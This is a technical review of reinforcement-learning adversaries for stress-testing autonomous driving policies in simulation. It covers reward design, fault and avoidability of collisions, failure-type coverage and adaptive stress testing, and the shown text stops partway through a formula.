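# Reinforcement learning for finding critical failures in autonomous driving policies: earlier methods and their shortcomings

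## How a learned adversary tests a driving policy

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides how the car moves, including when to brake, when to change lanes and how closely to follow the car ahead. Developers test these policies on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators. In a simulator, the tester also controls the other road users. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used that control to search for crashes by training a simulated car or pedestrian, through reinforcement learning, to make the driving policy fail. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that scored well.

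The tested policy is the driving software whose failures the tester wants to find, and it stays fixed throughout the test. Papers often call it the "system under test" and its car the "ego vehicle". The adversary, which does learn, controls one or more simulated road users.

The adversary needs no access to the tested policy's code. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this as black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without examining the internals. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but it has difficulty with large systems, and a neural network with millions of parameters is generally too large for it. Black-box testing can handle large systems, but a search that finds no failures does not prove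 that there are none, and further testing can only raise confidence.

### States, actions and the return

In *Dynasto*, a testing method from 2026, the adversary is one car that shares the road with one tested car. Each episode, or simulated run, ends when there is a crash or after 40 steps. At each step, the adversary receives eight numbers, the position and velocity of both cars along and across the road, and picks a lane change or a change of speed. The simulator carries out that choice, lets the tested policy react as it would to any other car, and returns a reward. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the adversary so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely.

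The textbook name for this loop is a Markov decision process. Its state $s_t$ is everything about step $t$ that the next moment depends on, here the eight numbers. The action $a_t$ is what the adversary does. Transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ give the chance of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cars got there. The reward $r_t$ is the score for the step. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the adversary has a policy too. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the discounted return,

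$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the adversary's policy with the highest average return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a collision, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A crash at step 10 gives a return of about 0.90, a crash at step 40 gives about 0.67, and an episode without a crash gives 0. The best adversary under this reward causes a crash in as many episodes as it can and, other things equal, causes it early in the episode.

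The tested policy does not appear in the formula because it is part of the transition probabilities, which depend on how the tested car reacts. It has to stay fixed during training, since changing it would change those probabilities and make what the adversary had learned outdated. Sometimes the adversary cannot see the whole state, for instance when several adversarial cars each have their own view of the road. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model writes the rewards, uses the "partially observed" version of the process, where each adversary acts on its own observation. The return keeps the same form.

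Papers in this field constantly name the algorithm that does the adjusting. Five names recur:

- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the return, and reinforces actions that beat the prediction.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and learns from stored experience.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far the policy may move in one update, so that a single bad batch of episodes does little harm.
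- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets much the same restraint with simpler computation.
- MAPPO is PPO for several agents that train together.

Qiu and colleagues use MAPPO, and they list earlier adversaries that other groups trained with A2C to provoke rear-end collisions and with DDPG to create difficult lane changes. All of these algorithms train the adversary to increase its return, but the tester separately decides what the return measures by writing the reward.

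### Random driving and rare failures

A tester could skip the learning, fill the simulator with ordinary traffic and wait. If the tested policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, then $n$ independent episodes contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a policy fails in 1 of every 100,000 episodes on average, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 300,000 episodes. Stopping at 100,000 leaves a 37% chance of seeing none. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes that a test of $1/p$ samples cannot reliably distinguish a car with accident probability $p$ from one that never has accidents. It adds that the test must start over if even one line of planning code changes.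 The 300,000 episodes contain three failures on average, probably of the most common type. A type ten times rarer would take about three million episodes to find with the same probability.

Mature systems can fail even more rarely. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article from November, reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's data page gives a rate of 0.67 such crashes per million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles, against 3.77 per million for the human benchmark. If each simulated episode covered half a mile of the same driving, about one episode in three million would contain an injury crash, and the 95% rule would require nine million episodes. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo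 robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Both totals cover more than one version of the driving policy. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

The 2022 paper *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* traces the difficulty of finding failures to the combination of rare events and a very large space of driving situations. Even a simple adversary with five options at each of 40 steps can produce about $9\times10^{27}$ different action sequences, and perhaps very few of them lead to a failure.

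Deliberately choosing test situations can reveal failures in far fewer episodes than drawing them at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five driving agents in a racing simulator and counted the episodes needed before each one hit a wall. The median was 1,000 on randomly drawn tracks and 5 when a learned predictor of failure picked the tracks. The experiment included no adversarial cars, so it supports guided search in general but not adversarial traffic in particular. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide much training data for the predictor, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often and in related ways.

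### What the reward asks for

An adversary faces the same shortage of examples. If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, every episode before the first failure returns zero, and the training algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Researchers therefore often add a shaping reward, commonly based on distance, to guide learning before any failure has occurred. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a test in which a simulated pedestrian tries to get hit by a car approaching a crosswalk. If an episode ends without a collision, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the pedestrian and the car. The pedestrian starts moving close to the car early in training, and the adversary finds collisions sooner, but this kind of reward can also bias the search towards some failures.

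The reward for the failure itself matters more, since it is the adversary's only definition of failure. If any collision earns the full reward, an easy solution is to drive into the tested car. An adversary that does this in every episode earns a nearly perfect return, but the tester learns only that other cars can hit the tested car. The training has still worked correctly, because the reward counted every collision as a failure.

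A long list of crashes is therefore weak evidence that a test method works. An evaluation should check whether the method finds failures, whether the tested policy is at fault for them, and how many types of failure the method covers. The first is easy to measure by the success rate, which is the share of simulated episodes in which the adversary causes the failure the tester is counting. Fault and the number of failure types need more careful measurement.

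### At fault and avoidable

A responsible failure is one that the tested policy caused by making a mistake. Papers also call these failures "AV-responsible" or "effective". An avoidable collision is one that the tested car could physically have prevented, whoever was at fault. Two ordinary accidents show the difference.

In the first case, the adversary cuts into the tested car's lane 20 metres ahead while driving 10 metres per second slower, and the tested car runs into it. The tested car had room to avoid the collision, though most people would blame the adversary for a reckless cut-in. A car that reacts within half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared closes only about 13 metres before the two speeds match. If the gap had been 10 metres, braking alone would not have been enough.

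In the second, the tested car follows the adversary at 20 metres per second with 5 metres between them. The adversary brakes hard and the tested car hits it from behind. With a half-second reaction time and equally strong brakes, the tested car needed a 10-metre gap to stop in time. It had no free lane to swerve into, so the crash was unavoidable once the adversary braked. The tested policy is still at fault because it chose to follow at 5 metres, and a longer gap would have prevented the crash.

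Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a formal model of fault, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, on five common-sense rules. The adversary is at fault in the first accident under the rule against cutting in recklessly, and the tested car is at fault in the second under the rule against hitting someone from behind. The fifth rule complicates this. It requires a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another one to do so, which means the tested car in the 20-metre cut-in also did something wrong. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and attributes a collision to the tested system whenever a careful and competent reference driver would have avoided it.

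Regulators also use avoidability. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) explain in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* that the standard for "preventable" is the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, which is less demanding than the physical limits of the car. What one paper calls "responsible" can therefore be close to what another calls "avoidable", and percentages from the two are not directly comparable.

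A driving policy cannot always prevent a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a car boxed in by others on a multi-lane road, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. Waymo's real-world crash counts include collisions in which another driver ran into a stopped Waymo car, because the company counts crashes regardless of fault. Of the roughly 180 injury crashes behind its figures, 88 were front-to-rear. Waymo declines to assign fault on the grounds that fault is a legal determination. In a simulator test, however, someone has to decide which crashes earn the adversary a reward.

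### Failure types and coverage

A failure type is a group of failures that arise in similar ways, such as collisions during a left lane change. Coverage is the share of a policy's failure types that a test method finds. An adversary that causes the same left-lane-change crash in every episode has a 100% success rate but has found only one failure type.

This happens easily because once an adversary collects the full reward by one route, finding a second doesn't raise its average return, so training doesn't encourage it to look for one. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods that search for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

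Policies that fail equally often can also have different weaknesses. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), the same adversarial method made two policies fail at the same rate, 51.43%. One of them, a simple rule that manages the gap to the car ahead, had collisions spread evenly over its front, sides and rear. The pattern was markedly different for the other, a planner that works from a map of the lanes. A developer who saw only the failure rates could not tell that the policies need different repairs.

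Coverage is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a policy's failure types. Qiu and colleagues choose three types in advance (collisions during left lane changes, collisions during right lane changes, and rear-end collisions) and score a method by how many it finds. This makes methods comparable, but finding a failure type outside the list doesn't change the score.

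## One adversarial car rewarded for collisions

The simplest learned adversary is a single car rewarded for hitting the tested car. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained such a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, to compare two collision-avoidance systems. In their worst-case benchmark, the tester trains a separate adversary against each system and measures how much training and driving time the adversary needs to cause a crash.

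### Three aims and one experiment

Behzadan and Munir describe three aims that a tester could give the adversary. In their example rewards, $d$ is the current distance between the adversary and the tested car, and each $\eta$ is 1 when the corresponding collision occurs and 0 otherwise.

- For a direct collision, the adversary has to hit the tested car itself. The reward is $R_t=\eta C-d$, where $C$ is the value of a collision.
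- For an induced collision, it has to make the tested car hit something else. The reward is $R_t=\eta_T C_T-d-\eta_{adv}C_{adv}$, which pays for a collision of the tested car and charges for a collision of the adversary.
- For trajectory manipulation, it has to exploit the tested car's evasive manoeuvres to push it onto another course, such as a different exit. The reward is $R_t=-d-d'$, where $d'$ is the distance between the tested car and the point it would have reached on the course the adversary wants.

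Under the second reward, both collision terms apply if the two cars hit each other. The adversary then receives $C_T-C_{adv}$, so it is still rewarded for a direct hit unless $C_{adv}$ is at least as large as $C_T$.

Behzadan and Munir tested only the first aim, with a collision worth 200 points:

$$R_t = 200\,\eta - d .$$

The distance term is a shaping reward. An adversary that stays 20 units away loses 20 points at every step, so ten steps at that distance cancel out the reward for one collision.

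One of the two tested policies was a neural network trained with DDPG, as the adversary was. The other was Olethros, a ready-made TORCS driver based on model-predictive control, which plans by predicting the results of possible manoeuvres. In the journal version, Behzadan and Munir (2019) also report damage and state that three other computer-driven cars shared the track.

| Average over 100 runs | Olethros | DDPG-trained driver |
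|---|---|---|
| Episodes until the adversary's training converged | 470 | 890 |
| Simulated time to collision | 22.44 s | 51.31 s |
| Adversary's best return | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Damage | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The adversary needed almost twice as many episodes against the DDPG-trained driver and took more than twice as long to hit it. Behzadan and Munir concluded that this driver resists direct collisions better. They also took the higher return as a sign of weakness, so they called the driver "more resilient but less robust".

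The returns are hard to interpret. A single step can add at most 200 points, so a return of 13,900 requires at least 70 steps that count as a collision, and 15,400 requires at least 77. The simulation must have continued after the first contact, and the adversary must have collected points for as long as it touched the tested car or kept hitting it. A higher return may mean only that the contact lasted longer. Time to collision is easier to interpret, but on a race track it also depends on the tested car's speed, since a fast car takes longer to catch.

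A worst-case benchmark also depends on how well its adversary is trained. If training stalls against one policy, that policy looks resilient whether or not it is. The 2018 version states that training will converge whenever the adversary's goal is reachable, but DDPG with neural networks has no such guarantee, and the journal version omits the statement.

### Hits from behind

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, objected to the crashes that Behzadan and Munir published as examples. In these, the adversary came up behind the tested car at high speed. The tested car could hardly have escaped, and in a real accident the adversary would be at fault. They also expected that an adversary without limits would drive unlike any human, and they made a similar complaint about blame in earlier tests with simulated pedestrians.

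The objection matters less for Behzadan and Munir's purpose. A crash that is the rammer's fault can still help someone assess how well two cars withstand deliberate ramming. But a developer looking for mistakes to fix learns little from it, and if no driving policy could have avoided the crash, it can't be used to distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

### An adversary in front

Kuutti and colleagues put the adversary in front of the tested car on a straight road and let it control only its acceleration. Because it cannot steer, it cannot swerve into the tested car or drop behind it and ram it. They trained the adversary with A2C in episodes that ran at 25 steps per second and ended after five minutes or at a collision.

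The tested policies were two neural networks that follow the car ahead by accelerating and braking. One had learned by imitation, copying demonstrations of good driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. Both try to stay two seconds behind the car in front. This gap in seconds is the time headway,

$$t_h=\frac{x}{v},$$

where $x$ is the distance to the car in front and $v$ is the follower's speed. A car doing 25 metres per second with 50 metres of free road ahead has a headway of two seconds.

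The adversary's reward at each step is

$$r=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\,100\right).$$

It receives 0.5 points when the follower is two seconds behind, 1 point at one second and 10 points at a tenth of a second. Without the cap of 100, the reward would become infinite at contact. The reward rises as the headway shrinks, and a crash earns no separate bonus.

The discount factor makes a crash worth more than steady following, even though the crash ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, following at a two-second headway forever is worth only $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$ points, while the moment of collision alone is worth up to 100. Without discounting, following at that headway for the full five minutes, or 7,500 steps, would earn 3,750 points, far more than a crash in the first minute.

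Kuutti and colleagues also limited the adversary's braking to 6 metres per second squared and its acceleration to 2. They kept its speed within a highway range, with a minimum of 12 or 17 metres per second and a maximum of 30 or 35.

These limits tend to make a collision the follower's fault, because a follower that keeps its own target distance and brakes in time doesn't crash. If both cars are doing 30 metres per second with a two-second headway, the gap is 60 metres. If the adversary then brakes as hard as it can to 12 metres per second, a follower that reacts after half a second and brakes equally hard loses 9 metres of that gap. The simulator also varied the grip of the road, and on the most slippery setting a car can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. Even if the adversary could still brake at 6 metres per second squared on that surface, the follower would lose only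 about 23 of the 60 metres.

In this set-up, a collision is normally avoidable and the tested policy's fault. However, Kuutti and colleagues infer this from the limits rather than by examining each collision.

*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) rules out attacks from behind in a different way. The adversary may change lanes on a two-lane highway, but it starts in front of the tested car, and the episode ends in the tested car's favour as soon as that car overtakes. The trained adversaries caused a collision in 95% of test episodes on average, compared with 39% for a car that chose its actions at random.

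The cars in that experiment started only half a metre to two metres apart, so many of the crashes may have been unavoidable. Doreste and colleagues then trained the tested car further against their most successful adversary, and its failure rate in testing fell to zero. It had learned to slow to its minimum speed. A car with the same controls could therefore avoid this adversary's crashes by driving slowly, which removes much of that doubt.

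### What ten hours of manual tests missed

Kuutti and colleagues trained adversaries against both policies in four speed ranges, with five training runs of 2,500 episodes for each combination. Each policy therefore faced 50,000 episodes. The imitation-learned policy crashed 11,227 times, in 22% of its episodes, and the reinforcement-learned policy crashed 16 times, in 0.03%.

The imitation-learned policy crashed most when the adversary could drive slowly. It had learned from driving between 17 and 30 metres per second, and adversaries confined to that range caused an average of 487 collisions per training run. Lowering the minimum speed to 12 metres per second raised the average to 800, while raising only the maximum, to 35, reduced it to 315. The reinforcement-learned policy crashed only when the adversary could reach 35 metres per second.

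Both policies had earlier completed ten hours of manually designed tests without a collision. Engineers had specified the lead car's movements, including emergency manoeuvres, and the simulator had varied details such as speed and acceleration. The imitation-learned policy looked safer in these tests, with a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds compared with 1.11 for the other policy, but the adversarial test reversed that ranking.

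The manual tests were much shorter, though, since ten hours is only 120 five-minute episodes. Against the imitation-learned policy, the adversaries needed 245 episodes on average to cause their first collision in the most productive speed range and 1,031 in the least productive. An adversarial test that stopped after ten hours would usually have found no collisions either. The experiment shows that the weakness exists and that a learned adversary finds it, but measuring how much the learning helped would require a manual or random test of the same length.

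### One collision behaviour per training run

Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run settled on a single way of causing collisions, which could differ greatly between runs. In one run, the adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it first slowed both cars down, then accelerated to its top speed, waited for the follower to speed after it, and braked.

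Both behaviours exploit the same flaw in the imitation-learned policy, which keeps accelerating as long as its headway is above two seconds, even if the car ahead is much slower and already braking. A developer could reasonably count the two behaviours as one failure type. All 11,243 collisions in the experiment were rear-end collisions, because no other kind is possible with one lane and one adversary. Later work with several adversarial cars tries to remove that restriction.

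A toy example shows why an adversary tends to settle on one behaviour. Suppose that it can attempt three failure types, which succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and that every success earns one point. If it attempts them with probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, its expected reward is

$$J=0.9\,w_1+0.6\,w_2+0.3\,w_3 .$$

Dividing the attempts equally gives 0.6. Moving attempts from the second or third type to the first always raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 0.9 when every attempt is of the first type. The success rate rises from 60% to 90%, but the number of failure types found drops from three to one.

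This accounts for the single behaviour but not for the differences between runs, since a perfect optimiser would choose the first type every time. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study gradient ascent, in which training repeatedly shifts the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In the toy example, the balance between types $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

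$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i\,(p_i-\bar p)-w_j\,(p_j-\bar p),$$

where $p_i$ is the success probability of type $i$ and $\bar p$ is the adversary's current average. How much better than average a type performs counts only in proportion to how often the adversary already attempts it. A type that is common at the start therefore has an advantage.

Suppose an untrained adversary attempts the three types 5%, 60% and 35% of the time. Its average success is 0.51. The first type's term is $0.05\times0.39\approx0.02$ and the second's is $0.60\times0.09\approx0.05$, so the second type gains more even though it succeeds less often.

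Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that such starting values determine which outcome wins is too strong for this example. Once the adversary attempts the first type more often than the third, its average exceeds 60%, the second type becomes worse than average, and exact gradient ascent gradually shifts all attempts to the first. But real training uses a limited sample of episodes. It can stop before this shift happens, or the adversary can go so long without attempting the first type that it never learns how well that type works. Runs with different random starts can then end on different types.

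The theory plausibly explains what Kuutti and colleagues saw, but their experiment does not test it. The theory concerns a single choice among labelled outcomes, while their car chooses an acceleration up to 7,500 times per episode. Sinha and colleagues did observe the effect in a small grid world with four equally rewarding regions, where a standard training algorithm concentrated most of its attempts on one region.

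Their remedy is to divide each reward by the frequency of the outcome that earned it. The toy adversary would then attempt the three types in proportion to their success rates, or 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. To use this remedy, a tester would first need a way to sort collisions into types.

### Entropy bonuses

Reinforcement learning has an older device against narrow behaviour, the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and the bonus adds it to the reward:

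$$J_\tau=\sum_i w_i\,p_i+\tau H(w),\qquad H(w)=-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i .$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the value of variety relative to success. The best probabilities are now proportional to $\exp(p_i/\tau)$. For the toy adversary, this gives:

| Temperature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 88% |
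| 1 | 43.7% | 32.4% | 24.0% | 66% |

At a temperature of 1, the adversary attempts all three types often but succeeds less. At 0.1, it behaves almost as if there were no bonus. At this lower temperature, it would attempt the third type two or three times in 1,000 episodes, and the chance of seeing at least one failure of that type would be about 51%.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper about language models, proves that entropy-based regularisation prevents collapse because every option keeps a probability above zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that weak regularisation usually makes a nearly one-sided choice the optimum, because ordinary differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. In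 the toy example at a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0.3 in success makes the first type 20 times as likely as the second, and a gap of 0.6 makes it 403 times as likely as the third. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but a probability above zero is not enough for a tester with a limited number of episodes.

The toy example is also generous to the bonus, because it applies the bonus to the choice among failure types. Real entropy bonuses act on single actions. The adversary of Kuutti and colleagues had one. At every step, its network produced an average acceleration and a spread $\sigma$, and the simulator drew the actual acceleration from the resulting bell curve. The bonus was

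$$\beta H=10^{-4}\cdot\tfrac12\left(\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+1\right),$$

which depends only on the spread. Making the spread ten times wider adds about 0.0002, compared with rewards of between 0.5 and 100 per step.

A larger bonus would mainly make the adversary follow the same plan less smoothly. If the acceleration at each step deviated independently from its average by typically 1 metre per second squared, the 25 deviations in one second would mostly cancel and change the car's speed by only about 0.2 metres per second.

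Rietz and Stork (2023), in *Diversity for Contingency*, show the same limitation in an agent that had several routes to a goal. Although its algorithm rewarded entropy, the agent always took the middle route, with slight variations, and never learned the others. They explain that a single bell curve cannot represent a choice between two quite different actions, and that the other routes were longer and so earned less reward.

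Kuutti and colleagues instead recommend combining the results of several training runs, but this can still miss rare failure types. If 5% of runs settle on a particular failure type, five runs will miss it 77% of the time.

### Repairing the policy with what the adversary found

Narrow adversaries are a problem when developers train the driving policy on their attacks. In *ARC* (2021), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden trained the imitation-learned follower further against adversaries of the same kind, then trained five new adversaries against the retrained follower. An extra training term kept the follower close to its original driving style. The table gives the number of collisions with each new adversary over 2,500 episodes, averaged over the five.

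| Further training of the follower | Collisions with new adversaries |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| One adversary that no longer learned | 2,490 |
| 1 adversary that kept learning | 1,150 |
| 5 | 456 |
| 10 | 224 |
| 25 | 78 |
| 50 | 320 |

Training against one fixed adversary made the follower much worse because it adapted to that adversary's habits. It crashed in almost every episode against new adversaries, and it crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic, where the original follower had not crashed at all. Without the extra term, the follower avoided every collision by staying an average of 21 seconds behind the car in front, a gap too long for useful driving.

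With 25 adversaries learning alongside the follower, collisions fell by 90%. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that 50 adversaries did worse because the total number of training episodes stayed the same, so each adversary had half as many episodes. The results support their advice to use many training runs, because adversaries that developed separately gave the follower a wider range of attacks to learn from.

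Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) used the collisions as training data in a second follow-up, *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*. They took the last second before each of more than 11,000 collisions and trained a network to recognise the actions that had led to the crash. The same network learned safe actions from ordinary driving, and an extra term in the training loss pushed the two sets of actions apart. New adversaries caused no collisions with the finished policy.

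Only part of that improvement came from the collision data. A network of the same general type, trained only on ordinary driving, reduced the number from 800 to 63, although it crashed once in the ordinary driving test. The collision data and the separating term accounted for the rest. The new adversaries were also lead cars with the same limits as before, so the result is not evidence about cut-ins or any other failure type.

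These follow-ups at least count the kind of collision that the follower should have prevented. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still judge an adversary by how much reward the tested policy loses. Their adversary earns 1 point if only the tested car collides, 0.5 if both cars are in a collision, and −1 if only the adversary collides. The 1-point case resembles Behzadan and Munir's induced collision, but ramming remains attractive because an adversary that can always hit the tested car earns 0.5 per episode. Setting up a crash between the tested car and a third vehicle earns more only if it works more than half the time.

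The tested policy is rewarded for high speed and for staying in the right-hand lane, and penalized for collisions. An adversary can therefore lower the policy's score just by slowing it down or making it change lanes. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the score fell and that further training against the adversary raised it again, but they do not check who was at fault in the collisions.

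## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely collision

Kuutti and colleagues kept their adversary plausible by limiting its speed and braking. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead penalises the adversary for improbable behaviour. It uses a statistical model of how people move and how sensors err to search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a tester who ignores probability can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driving policy to avoid a collision.

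### Origin in aircraft collision avoidance

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

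The simulator normally drew the pilots' manoeuvres at random from a model based on radar records of the national airspace. Under AST, an algorithm called the solver acts as the adversary by controlling these random elements. At each step it picked a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the solver could return to a promising situation without access to the internal state of ACAS X.

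The solver found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft tests. Lee and colleagues chose starting situations likely to lead to trouble, so these proportions are not failure rates.

Some of the failures came from a real flaw in ACAS X that its developers already knew about. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some three-aircraft encounters each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same climb-rate instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass.

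### Why the reward uses logarithms

Let $a_t$ be the values of the random elements at step $t$, and let $E$ be the set of states that count as failures. The statistical model gives each choice a probability $p(a_t\mid s_t)$. The probability of a whole path is the product of these step probabilities, so AST looks for

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(a_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T\in E .$$

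Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas this formula multiplies probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(a_t\mid s_t).$$

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the path with the highest sum of log probabilities is also the most probable path. Suppose two three-step paths both end in a collision. The first has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.125, and their logarithms add up to −2.08. The second has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.081, and their logarithms add up to −2.51. Both the products and the sums of logarithms rank the first path higher. Adding the probabilities themselves would give 1.5 and 1.9 and wrongly select the second path.

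The original reward follows directly:

$$R_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the state is in } E\\ -\infty & \text{if the episode ends without a failure}\\ \log p(a_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

The return of a path that ends in failure is the logarithm of its probability, and every other path has a return of minus infinity. This requires a discount factor of 1, because a smaller factor would penalize an improbable action less if it came later in the episode.

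The infinite penalty gives a near miss the same score as two aircraft passing miles apart. Lee and colleagues therefore shaped the reward by replacing the infinite penalty with a large finite one that grew with the closest distance between the aircraft.

### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to a car approaching a crosswalk on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. The tested policy was a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. In its standard form, the model sets the car's acceleration to

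$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The constants are the maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$, the minimum gap $s_0$ and the desired headway $T$ in seconds. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$, which was 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second) in this test. When $s$ falls below the desired gap $s^*$, the last term makes the car brake.

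Koren and colleagues made the driving model treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead. A crossing pedestrian has almost no speed along the road, so the car brakes as it would for a stationary vehicle. However, the model ignores pedestrians until they are in the road. Koren and colleagues knew that this was unsafe, but they did not need a safe policy to show that AST could make a driving policy fail.

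At each step the solver chose six numbers per pedestrian. Two were the pedestrian's accelerations along and across the road, and four were errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The solver could therefore cause a collision through the pedestrian's movements, through faulty sensing or through both. There were three starting positions:

- In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres short of the centre of the car's lane and walks across at 1.4 metres per second.
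- In scenario 2, the pedestrian starts 4 metres short of the centre and walks at the same speed.
- In scenario 3, one pedestrian starts as in scenario 1, and a second approaches from the other side, 5 metres from the centre of the lane.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, by Koren and colleagues, later describes this test with the car starting 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second. If the car keeps that speed, it arrives after 3.1 seconds. In scenario 2, a pedestrian who walks straight on reaches the centre of the lane after 2.9 seconds. In scenario 1, the pedestrian reaches the centre after 1.4 seconds and is 2.4 metres past it when the car arrives, so a collision requires some unusual movement.

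### The penalty for improbable steps

The reward in the crosswalk test was

$$R_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for a collision}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,d & \text{if the episode ends without one}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the expected action relative to its normal variation. When the components of the action vary independently, it is

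$$M=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2},$$

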